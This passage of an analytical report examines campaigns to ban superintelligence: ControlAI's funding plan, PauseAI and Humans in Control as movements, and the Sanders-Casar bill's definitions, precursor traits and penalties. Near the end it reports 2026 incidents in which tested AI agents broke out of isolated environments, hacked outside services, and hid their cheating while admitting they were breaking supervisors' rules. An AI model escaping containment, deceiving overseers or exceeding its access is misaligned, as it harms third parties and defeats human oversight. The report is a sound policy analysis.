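| Activity | $50 million a year | $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing Congress | About 18 full-time advocates | Two or three times as many, with strong existing networks |
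| Marketing staff | About 6, most on $100,000–200,000 | About 20, on $200,000–400,000 |
| Public awareness in the United States | About 2 billion advert views | At least a dozen views for every citizen |
| Journalists, academics, religious leaders and others | One general team for English-speaking countries | A team for each of the main groups, and work in other regions |

The smaller budget would also pay for about six people to approach legislators in a few American states. ControlAI could more than triple its British work and build an operation the size of its current British one in every other G7 country and at the European Union's institutions. Another $5 million would pay for at least one advocate in each of many other countries. Eighteen advocates would have time to meet every member of Congress within three to six months, though Miotti and colleagues admit that the advocates might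 often meet a staff member instead.

Advertising is the largest item that Miotti and colleagues price, at $16 million. At about $9 per thousand views, a typical YouTube price, that would buy nearly 1.8 billion views. Because prices vary widely, they give a range of 700 million to 5.3 billion. They also assume that 60% of the advertising money would go to the United States. If the $16 million is the worldwide total, the American share would buy about 1.1 billion views at the typical price, or four per American adult.

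Four views would not be enough, because they expect people to need seven to ten to remember a message. They suggest concentrating on a tenth of American adults, who would each see the adverts about thirty times. This might work well as advertising, but on their own figures $50 million would leave only a minority well informed, which fits badly with their view that awareness must spread throughout society before officials will act.

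That minority would be useful if it pressured politicians. ControlAI hopes to grow its mailing list from 180,000 people to 2 million within a year. About 2% of subscribers now act on each request to contact their representatives. At that rate, 2 million people would send 40,000 messages per request, or about 90 for each House of Representatives district if all the subscribers were American. Miotti and colleagues expect the rate to fall as the list grows, though by less than a factor of ten. They would therefore target selected states, perhaps those that decide presidential elections.

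The British evidence suggests that such messages win few politicians by themselves. lgonza and the co-author estimate that over 10,000 emails from British subscribers produced between five and ten supporters, or at least a thousand emails for each. About half of the briefings produced a supporter. Adverts may still help in ways that are harder to count, such as by making politicians more willing to accept a meeting. But a handful of advisers have produced ControlAI's best results so far, and much of the new money would go to other work.

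### A 10% chance of success

Miotti and colleagues put the chance of winning an international ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million. They say the numbers come "mostly" from gut feeling, after they had considered six barriers:

1. ControlAI must keep a good internal culture while it grows very fast.
2. Its lower estimates must hold, such as the number of views that a dollar buys.
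3. The approach must work on the larger scale, and donors must keep paying if it takes more than a year.
4. The issue must become one of the ten most prominent in the United States and two or three other major countries.
5. Governments must act on a correct understanding of the risk, and public debate must not become too confused for that.
6. An international ban must follow, and either the United States and China join and enforce it, or the countries behind it are strong enough to deter those outside.

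Suppose ControlAI has a one-in-three chance of passing the sixth once it has passed the others. For an overall chance of 10%, it would need a nearly 80% chance of passing each of the first five. That is optimistic for the fourth alone, since few subjects ever reach the top ten and extinction from AI would have to displace the cost of living or immigration.

Readers of the rationalist forum LessWrong raised the same problem. In the discussion titled *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, one reader complained that the plan doesn't explain why the higher figure is 30% and not 3% or 0.3%. Another answered that rationalists often use gut-level probabilities to express how confident they are, which is a fair defence of stating a number but doesn't give donors a reason to trust this particular one.

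Miotti and colleagues argue that a small budget could be enough. Campaigns over abortion or marijuana are expensive because each side spends money to defeat the other, they say, but almost nobody wants to die from superintelligence. Miotti (2026) extends the argument to governments in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, saying that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

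But people can oppose a ban without favouring extinction. They may think that the risk is small, that safety research will succeed, or that a rival will cheat. The plan acknowledges that a ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages, which gives companies and armed forces a strong motive to believe these arguments. If a ban came close to passing, the companies would probably start spending heavily against it, and ControlAI would be in the kind of contest it expects to avoid.

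They also exaggerate how cheap the campaign would be, saying that $50 million is at most a tenth of what other major campaigns cost. Their footnote lists about $400 million for abortion campaigns in 2024, $185 million for marijuana legalisation and $220 million for Proposition 22, California's ballot measure on ride-hailing drivers. $50 million is between an eighth and about a quarter of those amounts, and ControlAI would need it every year.

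A donor who is very worried about extinction may not care whether the campaign's true chance of success is 10% or 1%, because even 1% would seem worth the money. But the same reasoning favours many other long shots, so the donor still has to compare ControlAI with the alternatives. By ControlAI's own estimates, each additional percentage point of success costs $5 million for the first $50 million spent and $22.5 million for the next $450 million. If those figures are even roughly right, a donor with $500 million should seriously consider other organisations before giving it all to ControlAI. Miotti and colleagues partly accept this, saying that with a budget of that size they would like to fund groups with different approaches.

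ControlAI is looking for a few rich donors who can give $100,000 or more, and is not set up to take smaller gifts. Gifts are not tax-deductible in either country, and American law does not require a 501(c)(4) to publish its donors' names. ControlAI's funding plan names no donors. Longterm Wiki, a third-party reference site, reports that ControlAI emerged from the AI company Conjecture and has disclosed no major funders, though a wiki is weak evidence on either point. Miotti and colleagues want politicians and experts to be open about what they believe. A list of ControlAI's large donors would help politicians see who is paying for the briefings.

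## PauseAI and Humans in Control as mass movements

PauseAI and Humans in Control recruit volunteers to put pressure on politicians, because they think even a convinced politician will do nothing without pressure from voters. ControlAI, by contrast, assumes that many politicians will back a ban once somebody explains the danger to them. PauseAI began in 2023, has groups in more than fifteen countries, and demands a worldwide pause on advanced AI. Humans in Control began in January 2026 and wants to make AI an issue in the 2028 US presidential election.

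### What PauseAI would pause

In an October 2024 proposal, PauseAI (2024) called for a halt to training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause would cover any such system that has more than 10^12 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), uses more than 10^25 FLOP in training, or is likely to be more capable than GPT-4. The capability test matters because efficient training can keep a capable system below the numerical limits. Training DeepSeek-V3, for example, took well under 10^25 FLOP.

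The computing limit matches the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill and is one-hundredth of Aguirre's cap. Companies passed GPT-4 long ago, so a government that adopted the proposal today would stop frontier training immediately. Narrow systems, such as those that detect cancer in medical images, could continue.

PauseAI wants every UN member state to sign a treaty that creates an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers would need the agency's approval even for training runs far below the prohibited size, perhaps starting at a billion parameters. They could release a finished model only after testers had found no dangerous capabilities. PauseAI also wants governments to consider restricting faster chips and the publication of better training methods, because people may one day be able to train a superintelligence on a home computer.

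PauseAI's proposed pause would last until developers could guarantee safety and the technology was under "strong democratic control". PauseAI says nobody should ever train such systems if alignment proves impossible. The democratic condition is stricter than the Future of Life Institute's requirement of public buy-in, because PauseAI would object to a superintelligence controlled by one company even if the public accepted it.

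A few months later, PauseAI (2025) changed the summary of its demand to a "temporary pause" on training "the most powerful general AI systems". This wording will not become outdated as the reference to GPT-4 will, but it no longer gives a specific threshold. "Temporary" also fits poorly, because the pause might have to last forever.

PauseAI is inconsistent about whether a country should pause alone. Both versions of its proposal say that individual countries, especially the United States, "can and should" do so right now, though they add that no country will keep it up for long unless others join. PauseAI's position had changed by mid-2026, when da Rui and Fournes wrote in its funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, that PauseAI asks for a binding treaty, "never a unilateral pause". They have good reason to prefer a treaty, because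 a standard objection to a pause is that China would overtake a West that stopped, but opponents can still quote the proposal's support for pausing alone.

### A small federation

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI as an online chat server. Since December 2025 it has had a small paid executive team under Maxime Fournes, who worked in deep learning for about ten years before becoming a full-time campaigner. National groups sign a charter and run most of their own work. They use the PauseAI name under a licence that the global organisation can revoke if a group departs from its message.

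PauseAI reports thousands of supporters and volunteers, and about two hundred people apply to volunteer each month. Its French branch, the first to support itself, has just over a hundred paying members. On these figures, PauseAI is not yet a mass movement, though it hopes to become one.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders, donors and three employees, so the international PauseAI has no branch of its own in the United States, the country that matters most to its demand. In a pitch for $50,000, PauseAI US (2024) argued that American campaigning was essential because most companies building advanced AI are American. The international PauseAI also has no organised presence in Asia.

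All this has cost under $600,000 since 2023, or roughly $200,000 a year. In mid-2026, PauseAI had enough money to last until October. Da Rui and Fournes offered donors three levels of funding:

| Annual budget | What it would buy |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | The existing executive team and two training conferences |
| About $1 million | Directors for operations, policy and fundraising, two more regional organisers, and money for new groups, especially in Asia |
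| About $3.5 million | Five regional organisers, public affairs staff in places such as Britain and the EU, paid campaigns, and about ten times as much money for national groups |

The largest budget is 7% of what ControlAI wants. Fournes is more than 80% confident that PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years with ten times its present resources. He does not estimate how likely the movement would then be to win a pause.

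### Convinced politicians who do nothing

Da Rui and Fournes imagine a ControlAI adviser briefing a member of the European Parliament. The member believes the briefing but does nothing, because acting on it would mean a fight with an industry that her government is courting, and no voter has ever written to her about the subject. If constituents had been writing to her for six months, the same briefing might have led her to act.

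They say that something similar happened in February 2026, when Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI that she agreed with it but needed more public support. This is thin evidence, because a politician who asks for more public support may be sincere or politely refusing.

The explanation is still plausible. Fournes compares politicians with the fund managers he observed when he worked in finance. A manager keeps his clients if he loses money along with the whole market, but is ruined if he loses it alone. Similarly, a politician risks less by joining an established movement than by speaking up first.

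PauseAI thinks a pause would need public demand, agreement among experts and leaders, political will in several major powers, a finished technical plan, and an organisation able to exploit a crisis. It mostly leaves building agreement among experts and developing the technical plan to groups such as ControlAI and MIRI.

PauseAI says it must grow now to be ready for a crisis. It takes the idea of a "moment of the whirlwind" from the activists Mark and Paul Engler, who use the phrase for a sudden surge of participation after a triggering event. On this view, only a movement that already exists can turn the surge into policy. By mid-2026, PauseAI had used its rapid-response system once, to send volunteers a briefing on the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model.

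### What the earlier movements show

PauseAI bases its recruiting on research about earlier campaigns. In 1986, the sociologist Doug McAdam published a study of applicants to Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause. According to da Rui and Fournes, those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having ties to other participants and organising experience, not in how strongly they believed.

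They also cite Damon Centola's work on complex contagion, which holds that people seldom take a risky public stand after seeing a message once and need to hear it repeatedly from several people they trust. If that is right, the advertising ControlAI plans to buy may make people aware of the danger without getting many of them to act.

PauseAI trains organisers to train other organisers, a method it traces to the civil rights organiser Ella Baker. In Germany, for example, a full-time volunteer helps a new local leader plan a first event, travels to the leader's city to hand out flyers, and then brings the group into a monthly call.

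Da Rui and Fournes respond to the complaint that many amateur letters won't persuade anyone by arguing that they don't have to. A letter is evidence that a voter cares enough to write, and professional briefers can supply the argument. Da Rui and Fournes rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that movements impress the powerful by showing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment.

Most of this research is about how movements find and keep members. A donor also needs to know how often movements get the policy they want, and the evidence on that is much weaker. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* cites the treaties against blinding laser weapons and ozone-damaging CFCs. These treaties show that countries can agree to ban a technology, but not that protesters made them do it. Da Rui and Fournes concede that countries reached earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong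 political constituency behind them. They argue that AI is different because companies and governments have much more to gain from continuing. They may well be right, but those larger gains also make a ban on AI harder to win than any of the precedents.

### Marches, letters and conferences

A handful of people attended PauseAI's first protest in May 2023. In February 2026 the group helped to organise a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which it calls the largest AI safety protest up to then. The donor appeal puts attendance at 300, while a PauseAI news item puts it at around 500. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports more than 300 people at that march and "hundreds" at a later one that PauseAI UK organised.

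The later figure is too vague to show whether the protests are still growing. The second march came after AI agents had broken into computer systems at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in July. PauseAI expects such events to draw people to protests, but this one didn't obviously start a surge. A September article about PauseAI in a German newspaper had the headline *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026), or "Why worry about AI drives only a few people onto the streets".

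PauseAI has had more success reaching politicians and professors than drawing crowds. Its German branch has briefed over forty members of the Bundestag, and 152 professors signed its statement calling for "red lines" on AI. Eight members of the European Parliament came to its Brussels conference in February 2026. PauseAI says the conference led Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, to suggest conditional limits on development above certain capability thresholds. A campaign around a summit in India involved twelve national groups and produced thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries.

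PauseAI's clearest claim to have changed a company's behaviour concerns Google DeepMind. Sixty British politicians signed PauseAI UK's open letter to Demis Hassabis, the company's head. Press coverage of the letter revealed that DeepMind had not given the British government's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but the timing alone cannot show that it did, and early testing falls far short of a pause.

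### Humans in Control and the 2028 election

Vael Gates founded Humans in Control because grassroots campaigning seemed to be missing from efforts to make AI safe. Jon Warnow, who co-founded the climate group 350.org and has worked on presidential campaigns, took over as executive director in August 2026. The organisation has a charitable arm for education and training, and a 501(c)(4) arm that can deal with candidates.

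In its announcement to donors and volunteers, Humans in Control gives three "ground rules":

- AI should assist people and not take their place.
- When AI does harm, the companies and governments behind it should answer for it.
- Nobody should build "AI we cannot control".

Humans in Control's "north star" is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that humans cannot control. Before that, the group wants the winner of the 2028 election to take "meaningful executive action" on AI safeguards in early 2029. Volunteers in early presidential primary states would go to events and ask candidates from every party what they would do about AI. The plan makes sense because candidates in a competitive primary may not have settled their views, and a small group can get attention in an early state. It works less well if superintelligence arrives before 2029, as some people in the movement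 expect. The group says it also supports efforts to get safeguards from the present administration.

The announcement gives no budget, membership total or number of events. It says volunteers have formed teams and given presentations in several states, but that it is too early to tell whether they will stay and build teams that can run without staff. The group then called for presentations across the country on 14 November 2026, under the name "AI Reality Check". It accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but not from founders or top executives.

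Humans in Control lists several ways it could fail, including slow growth and failure to win trust across party lines. One of its alliances makes that trust harder to win. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists it as a partner in a protest called for 20 October 2026, alongside the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and Schools Drop ICE. Those groups might put off a conservative who liked the three rules. The walkout's demand, "Freeze AI Now", also goes further than the rules, which would allow AI that helps people and stays under control.

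### "Superintelligence" and "AI we cannot control"

The third ground rule covers some systems that a ban on superintelligence would not. An AI agent that copied itself between computers faster than anyone could delete it would be out of control, even if it was no cleverer than a competent hacker. The July break-in is a milder case, and probably the one Humans in Control means when it mentions a loss of control that month. The agents got past their restrictions for a time, so the rule covers them only if "cannot control" includes a temporary escape.

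If scientists proved that a certain superintelligence would always obey its operators, the rule would permit it because it would be controllable. PauseAI would still object if the operators were a single company.

Humans in Control uses both ideas. Under the longer statement of its goal, no company or country could develop superintelligent AI without "strong scientific evidence that it can be controlled". This is clearer than the slogan because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under the slogan, a company could just say that it expected to control its system. Neither version sets a measurable limit like PauseAI's 10^25 FLOP.

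### What supporters hear and what donors hear

PauseAI justifies a pause to donors and the public in much the same way, arguing that superintelligence could be catastrophic, that companies and countries are racing towards it, and that only an international agreement can stop the race. The donor appeal adds that the pause is "an instrument", which PauseAI would drop if it found a better way to prevent catastrophe. It also says a large group of worried voters would help any serious safety policy. Only the 2024 proposal argues that a ban on training with copyrighted material would slow the growth of inequality as well as progress towards superintelligence.

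This does little to mislead anyone, since PauseAI does want a pause and published the appeal openly. Its jobs campaign is more questionable. Da Rui and Fournes tell donors that "AI is not just coming for your job" uses worries about employment to start a conversation about extinction. The campaign produced an estimated thousand or more emails to decision-makers in France alone. A director of PauseAI Australia said that about half of the people who join there care much less about extinction than about other AI problems. A politician who took every PauseAI email as a sign of fear about extinction would overestimate that fear.

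The gap is wider for Humans in Control. Its public material and its announcement to donors both cover children, jobs, accountability and human control. The public notice for its *AI Reality Check* advertises a talk about "our jobs, our kids, and our future" and describes the group as a movement for "commonsense AI rules". The donation page for its political arm covers harmful content, transparency and families. But neither the notice nor the donation page mentions superintelligence or an international agreement.

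The group has an obvious reason for this, since the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that everyday worries may be what gets extinction onto the political agenda.

Someone who goes to a talk at the local library may soon learn about the larger risks, because Humans in Control says its education programmes connect present harms to catastrophic ones. Small donors have more reason to complain. A parent who gave $20 after reading the donation page could reasonably think the money was for child safety rules, when the group's long-term goal is a treaty on superintelligence. The page contains nothing false and mentions keeping humanity in control of AI's future, but it needs one more sentence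 to make the treaty goal clear.

There is little evidence that the gateway works. Da Rui and Fournes report that at an assembly after the February march, people who had come because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". A marcher who was there disputed this in the comments, saying that each table had listed its worries, that nobody seemed to change their mind, and that the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause beforehand. Pull the Plug, one of those organisers, is a British group concerned with present harms. In the notice for its own march in December 2026, it complains of misinformation, surveillance and data centres and calls for regulation, but does not mention extinction or a pause.

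### Replies to the appeal

The appeal also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where several readers praised it and others doubted that public pressure matters much. One commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, thought PauseAI well worth funding but pointed out that the American executive branch had recently banned Fable, an Anthropic model, without any visible public movement demanding it. People with contacts in the White House might therefore have far more influence than marchers. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without public pressure, but made the narrower claim that they won't keep to a long international pause without it, and that a later president can undo what one president does overnight. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that the movement is more useful for keeping a pause than for getting one.

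Another reader had not donated because PauseAI does not operate in the United States or China, where the companies that matter are based. The reader guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if it began with American policymakers rather than Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for this. An Australian volunteer answered that Australia has some influence on both countries because it has good relations with the United States and trades heavily with China. Someone else suggested that neutral countries could propose terms that neither superpower would see as surrender. Neither commenter explained how protests in London or Paris would change minds in Beijing.

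Some readers feared that companies might channel public anger into rules that protect them from competitors, or that politicians might use it for some other purpose. Da Rui replied that a movement is most likely to be taken over in this way when its members share a grievance but have no clear demand, and gave Occupy Wall Street as an example. PauseAI's defences are its single demand, its charter and its refusal to take sides between political parties. It also promises to disown anyone who advocates violence.

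PauseAI's charter cannot protect its reputation from the conduct of PauseAI US, a separate organisation. One reader complained that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, makes personal attacks on social media against people who work with AI companies or attend events with their staff. PauseAI US staff defended telling people that such work is wrong, and said their main priority is arranging meetings between volunteers and congressional offices. Another commenter doubted that disclaimers would stop the public from judging the two organisations together.

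The reader from CeSIA also thought policymakers would find other wording more palatable than "pause". Benjamin Schmidt, who co-leads PauseAI Germany, argued against waiting to ask for a pause, because it may become harder or impossible later. Fournes said a movement needs one simple demand, and policy groups can adapt the pitch for politicians. That division of labour carries a risk for PauseAI, because a politician who hears "pause" from voters and "kill switch" from a policy adviser can vote for the kill switch and tell the voters he listened to them.

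## The American and British bills to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress, would turn most of the campaigners' demands into law. It would permanently ban superintelligence and several abilities that could lead to it, pause the training of large models, and create a government department to enforce the rules. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill with a similar aim on 8 September. Neither the American nor the British bill is likely to become law soon, but drafting a bill requires decisions that campaign slogans can omit, such as which systems to cover and who can be imprisoned.

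### Two bans and a pause

The American bill contains three restrictions, and they end in different ways:

| Restriction | What it covers | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Any system that meets the definition | Only repeal by Congress |
| Ban on "precursor" traits | Any system with at least one of six listed traits | Removal of the trait from the system |
| Pause on advanced AI | Models trained with 10^25 operations or more | A new department that is running and has set rules for safety and review |

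A person can reasonably support one of these measures and not another. For example, a researcher who expects somebody to solve alignment in twenty years might support the pause and oppose the permanent ban. The headline of Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, does not distinguish between them.

The permanent ban would stay in force even if scientists came to agree that superintelligence was safe, unlike the prohibitions that the Future of Life Institute and MIRI want. A later Congress could repeal it, but anyone with a safe design would have to win votes in both chambers.

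Some of the bill's supporters sound less absolute. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes two employees of AI companies who endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future". Both statements fit a conditional prohibition at least as well as a permanent one.

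The pause is weaker than the one PauseAI wants because it ends once rules exist, even if no one has shown that advanced AI is safe. A president who wanted fast development could appoint a sympathetic secretary, who could end the pause within months by issuing lenient rules. The pause could also last for years if a president left the post vacant.

### From "match or exceed" to "most domains"

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September but did not release the full text that day. Their early one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence more broadly than their press release of 23 September did. The press release appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

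| | Early summary | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Can "match or exceed" humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "Exceeds" humans "across most domains" |
| Near misses | Includes a system that somebody could easily modify to qualify | Not mentioned |
| Danger | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

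A system has to meet only one of the two tests, ability or danger. The new ability test does not cover AI that equals humans without surpassing them, which is what most people mean by AGI. It also excludes an AI that beats every human at mathematics, programming, chemistry and a dozen other subjects but is mediocre at everything else. Such an AI exceeds humans across a broad range of domains, but not across most of them.

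The change brings the bill's definition closer to the usual meaning of "superintelligence." The early wording included systems that only matched people at many tasks, whereas Bostrom uses the term for intellects that greatly exceed human performance in nearly every domain.

"Most domains" is still hard to apply, because there is no agreed list of domains. An AI that drafts contracts brilliantly but argues appeals badly might fail in law if law counts as one domain, yet pass in thirty domains if a regulator divides law into forty. The definition also doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform. The average adult knows little organic chemistry, so an AI could exceed average human performance across most academic subjects while falling far short of the best specialist in each. The Future of Life Institute's statement avoids this problem by requiring a system to outperform "all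 humans".

The danger test is no easier to apply, because no inspector could safely carry it out. MIRI's draft uses a similar definition but relies on its computing limits instead. In the American bill, the pause partly serves the same purpose as such limits, but only while it lasts.

The narrower definition allows fewer additional systems than a comparison of the two texts suggests. An AI that equalled humans at most things could do AI research as well as human researchers, which is one of the six forbidden traits. The redraft therefore removes human-level AI from the permanent ban on superintelligence but keeps it under the ban on precursors.

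### The forbidden traits

The bill's precursor ban would have the largest immediate effect. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill lists six precursor characteristics, defined as ones that "could lead to" superintelligence, and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The ban on deployment covers use inside a company as well as release to customers.

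The first trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. This is the bill's main defence against recursive self-improvement, a term it uses once and does not define. Another trait is the capacity to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. The sponsors also want to prohibit systems that can subvert shutdown commands, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

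These abilities would help a system escape human control. Forbidding them separately is meant to stop development while humans are still in charge.

But much simpler systems also have several of these abilities. A poker program deceives humans when it bluffs, yet it poses no risk of taking control. A spam filter that retrains itself on each day's mail could be said to modify its own functions. A court would probably interpret the statute to exclude the spam filter, but people who face prison for a mistake would want that exclusion written into the law.

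The ban on funding would also stop American investors from paying for a forbidden system in another country, even where the bill could not apply to the developer.

### The 10^25 line

The pause covers models trained with 10^25 operations or more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about twice that many to train GPT-4, the leading model when it was released in March 2023. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold, but only to decide which developers have extra duties to assess and report risks.

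Today's developers could pass 10^25 in about 28 hours with a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, at the speed MIRI's drafters assume. The pause would therefore cover every new frontier model from its second day of training, and probably many less advanced ones too. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. That is consistent with the threshold, since a program that reads X-rays usually needs far less computation.

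Models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, the threshold, will become more capable as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly saving from better algorithms that MIRI's drafters cite, a developer could have matched GPT-4 below the threshold within about eight months of its release. Over three years the saving would be a factor of 27, so a model trained just below the threshold in 2026 could equal one that would have taken thirteen times GPT-4's computation in 2023. DeepSeek-V3 is already an example of a highly capable model trained below the threshold.

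A low, fixed threshold suits a short pause better than a long one. If the department wrote its rules in a year, few developers would have time to build something dangerous with less than 10^25 operations. If the pause lasted a decade, the precursor ban would have to catch most of the dangerous models. That ban depends on testing a finished system, whereas a regulator can count operations during training.

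### What the department would do

The Department of Artificial Intelligence would be a cabinet department, like Defense or the Treasury, advised by a board of experts. Once its rules were in force, a developer of advanced AI would have to send the department a plan before starting work and get final approval before releasing the system to the public. The department would monitor the system for dangerous capabilities during development and after release.

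The Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Destroying a superintelligence makes more sense if inspectors find it before anyone has connected it to anything, because a trained model is a set of files that people can delete if no copies exist elsewhere. Otherwise, this duty seems to conflict with the case for the ban, which is that humans could not control such a system.

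Removing a capability may be harder than destroying the whole model. A model uses the same skill to find a weakness in a bank's software as it does to help the bank repair it, so engineers may be unable to remove one ability without removing the other. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves the ability in place. The bill's wording covers what a system has the capacity to do, so a model that always refused might still be illegal.

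The pause could last a long time if the department were slow to start. The Department of Homeland Security opened about two months after Congress created it in November 2002, but it inherited the staff and rules of 22 existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to hire people who understand frontier models, most of whom work for the companies it would regulate, and then write rules for a technology that nobody has licensed.

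### Twenty years and the "corporate death penalty"

A company that broke the bans or the pause could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. A court could force it to dissolve, cancel its charter and stop doing business for good. The government could also withdraw a company's authorisation to work on advanced AI, and take intellectual property and other assets connected with the offence.

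Individuals could go to prison for up to twenty years, which the sponsors say is similar to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide, certain company decision-makers and individuals outside any company could face prison, so the prison terms do not seem to be aimed at every engineer on a project.

Reason objects that these penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it anyway without a good reason. That could describe much of frontier AI development. Developers can't fully predict what a model will be able to do, and the leading companies publish warnings that their next model may have dangerous abilities. A prosecutor could present such a warning as proof that executives knew of the risk.

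The sponsors have a fair answer, since a law that punished only intentional violations would be nearly useless. Few companies would set out to build a system that can deceive its makers, but the fear is that they will build one by accident while trying to make something useful. The penalty might also discourage companies from looking for dangerous abilities or recording what they find. A bill that relies on developers to be honest about their own models should protect those who report a problem early.

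### A current model under each test

It is possible to put today's leading models through the bill part by part, using what their makers and outside evaluators have reported:

| Part of the bill | Would a leading model of late 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|
| "Match or exceed" humans across a broad range of tasks (early wording) | Probably, if the comparison is with ordinary professionals |
| "Exceeds" humans across most domains | Arguable against the average adult, unlikely against the best specialists |
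| Able to destroy or disempower humanity | No public evidence that any model can |
| Automates or greatly accelerates AI research | Probably |
| Hacks into computers | Yes |
| Deceives humans | Yes, on the evidence of the 2026 incidents |
| Helps to design weapons of mass destruction | The sponsors say that models can create new viruses, which comes close |
| Modifies its own functions | Depends on whether editing its own instructions or code counts |
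| 10^25 operations in training | Almost certainly |

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a briefing from the AI governance research centre GovAI, cites Anthropic's figures showing that AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision by August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely finish research tasks that would take its staff days. Both companies were describing their own products, but they had little reason to exaggerate to a Congress that was considering banning them.

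METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic. In November, according to Reason, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

If "most" means more than half of the extra speed, Anthropic would have improved at less than 1.5 times the old rate without AI's help. AI would then have raised the pace by at least a third, from 1.5 to 2 times the old rate. Lawyers could dispute whether a third counts as "greatly".

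These models are still well short of superintelligence on the usual definitions. Even the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) is one of the more aggressive, thinks AI that at least equals the best experts in every field is still to come. He expects it by 2030, and he thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away and may be only months away. A current model would therefore probably escape the permanent ban on superintelligence but still be illegal on several other grounds.

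### The case the sponsors make

Sanders and Casar rest much of their case on incidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face. It later acknowledged that the models had reached four other public services. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), over a thousand agents took part in the exercise and tried to hide their cheating while acknowledging to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during outside evaluations. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in the test settings gave it internet access.

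Sanders told reporters that "if the leaders acknowledge they are losing control", it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. His office says that the large AI companies have promised to halt or pause development if it became unsafe, but that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

The incidents are good evidence that companies can't reliably contain the systems they already have. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because people found the intrusions and stopped them. Two of the three companies' accounts also involve ordinary human error or a poorly isolated test environment. An opponent of the bill could say that the right response is better containment, which doesn't require a permanent ban. The sponsors could reply that if containment fails against today's models, it is unlikely to hold a far smarter system.

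The incidents do support one unusual feature of the bill, which is that it covers plans, training and internal use as well as release. All of them happened during testing, before the public had the systems or while companies were evaluating them, so a law that required approval only before release would have done nothing about them.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a milder rival bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, on 3 September, the same day Sanders and Casar announced theirs. It would have a federal agency publish standards for the safe use of AI agents. Common Dreams points out that the standards are voluntary, so companies could ignore them. Casar told reporters that no other industry works by letting companies set commitments according to their own tolerance for risk.

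The sponsors give several reasons for a ban. Sanders compares the possible harm to Chernobyl or a pandemic, and worries about democratic institutions and the financial system. Casar fears superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". Both attack the power of a few rich men, whom their press release calls "AI oligarchs". If a public body proposed to build superintelligence under democratic supervision, someone who objects mainly to oligarchs might accept the proposal, but someone who thinks nobody can control superintelligence would still reject it.

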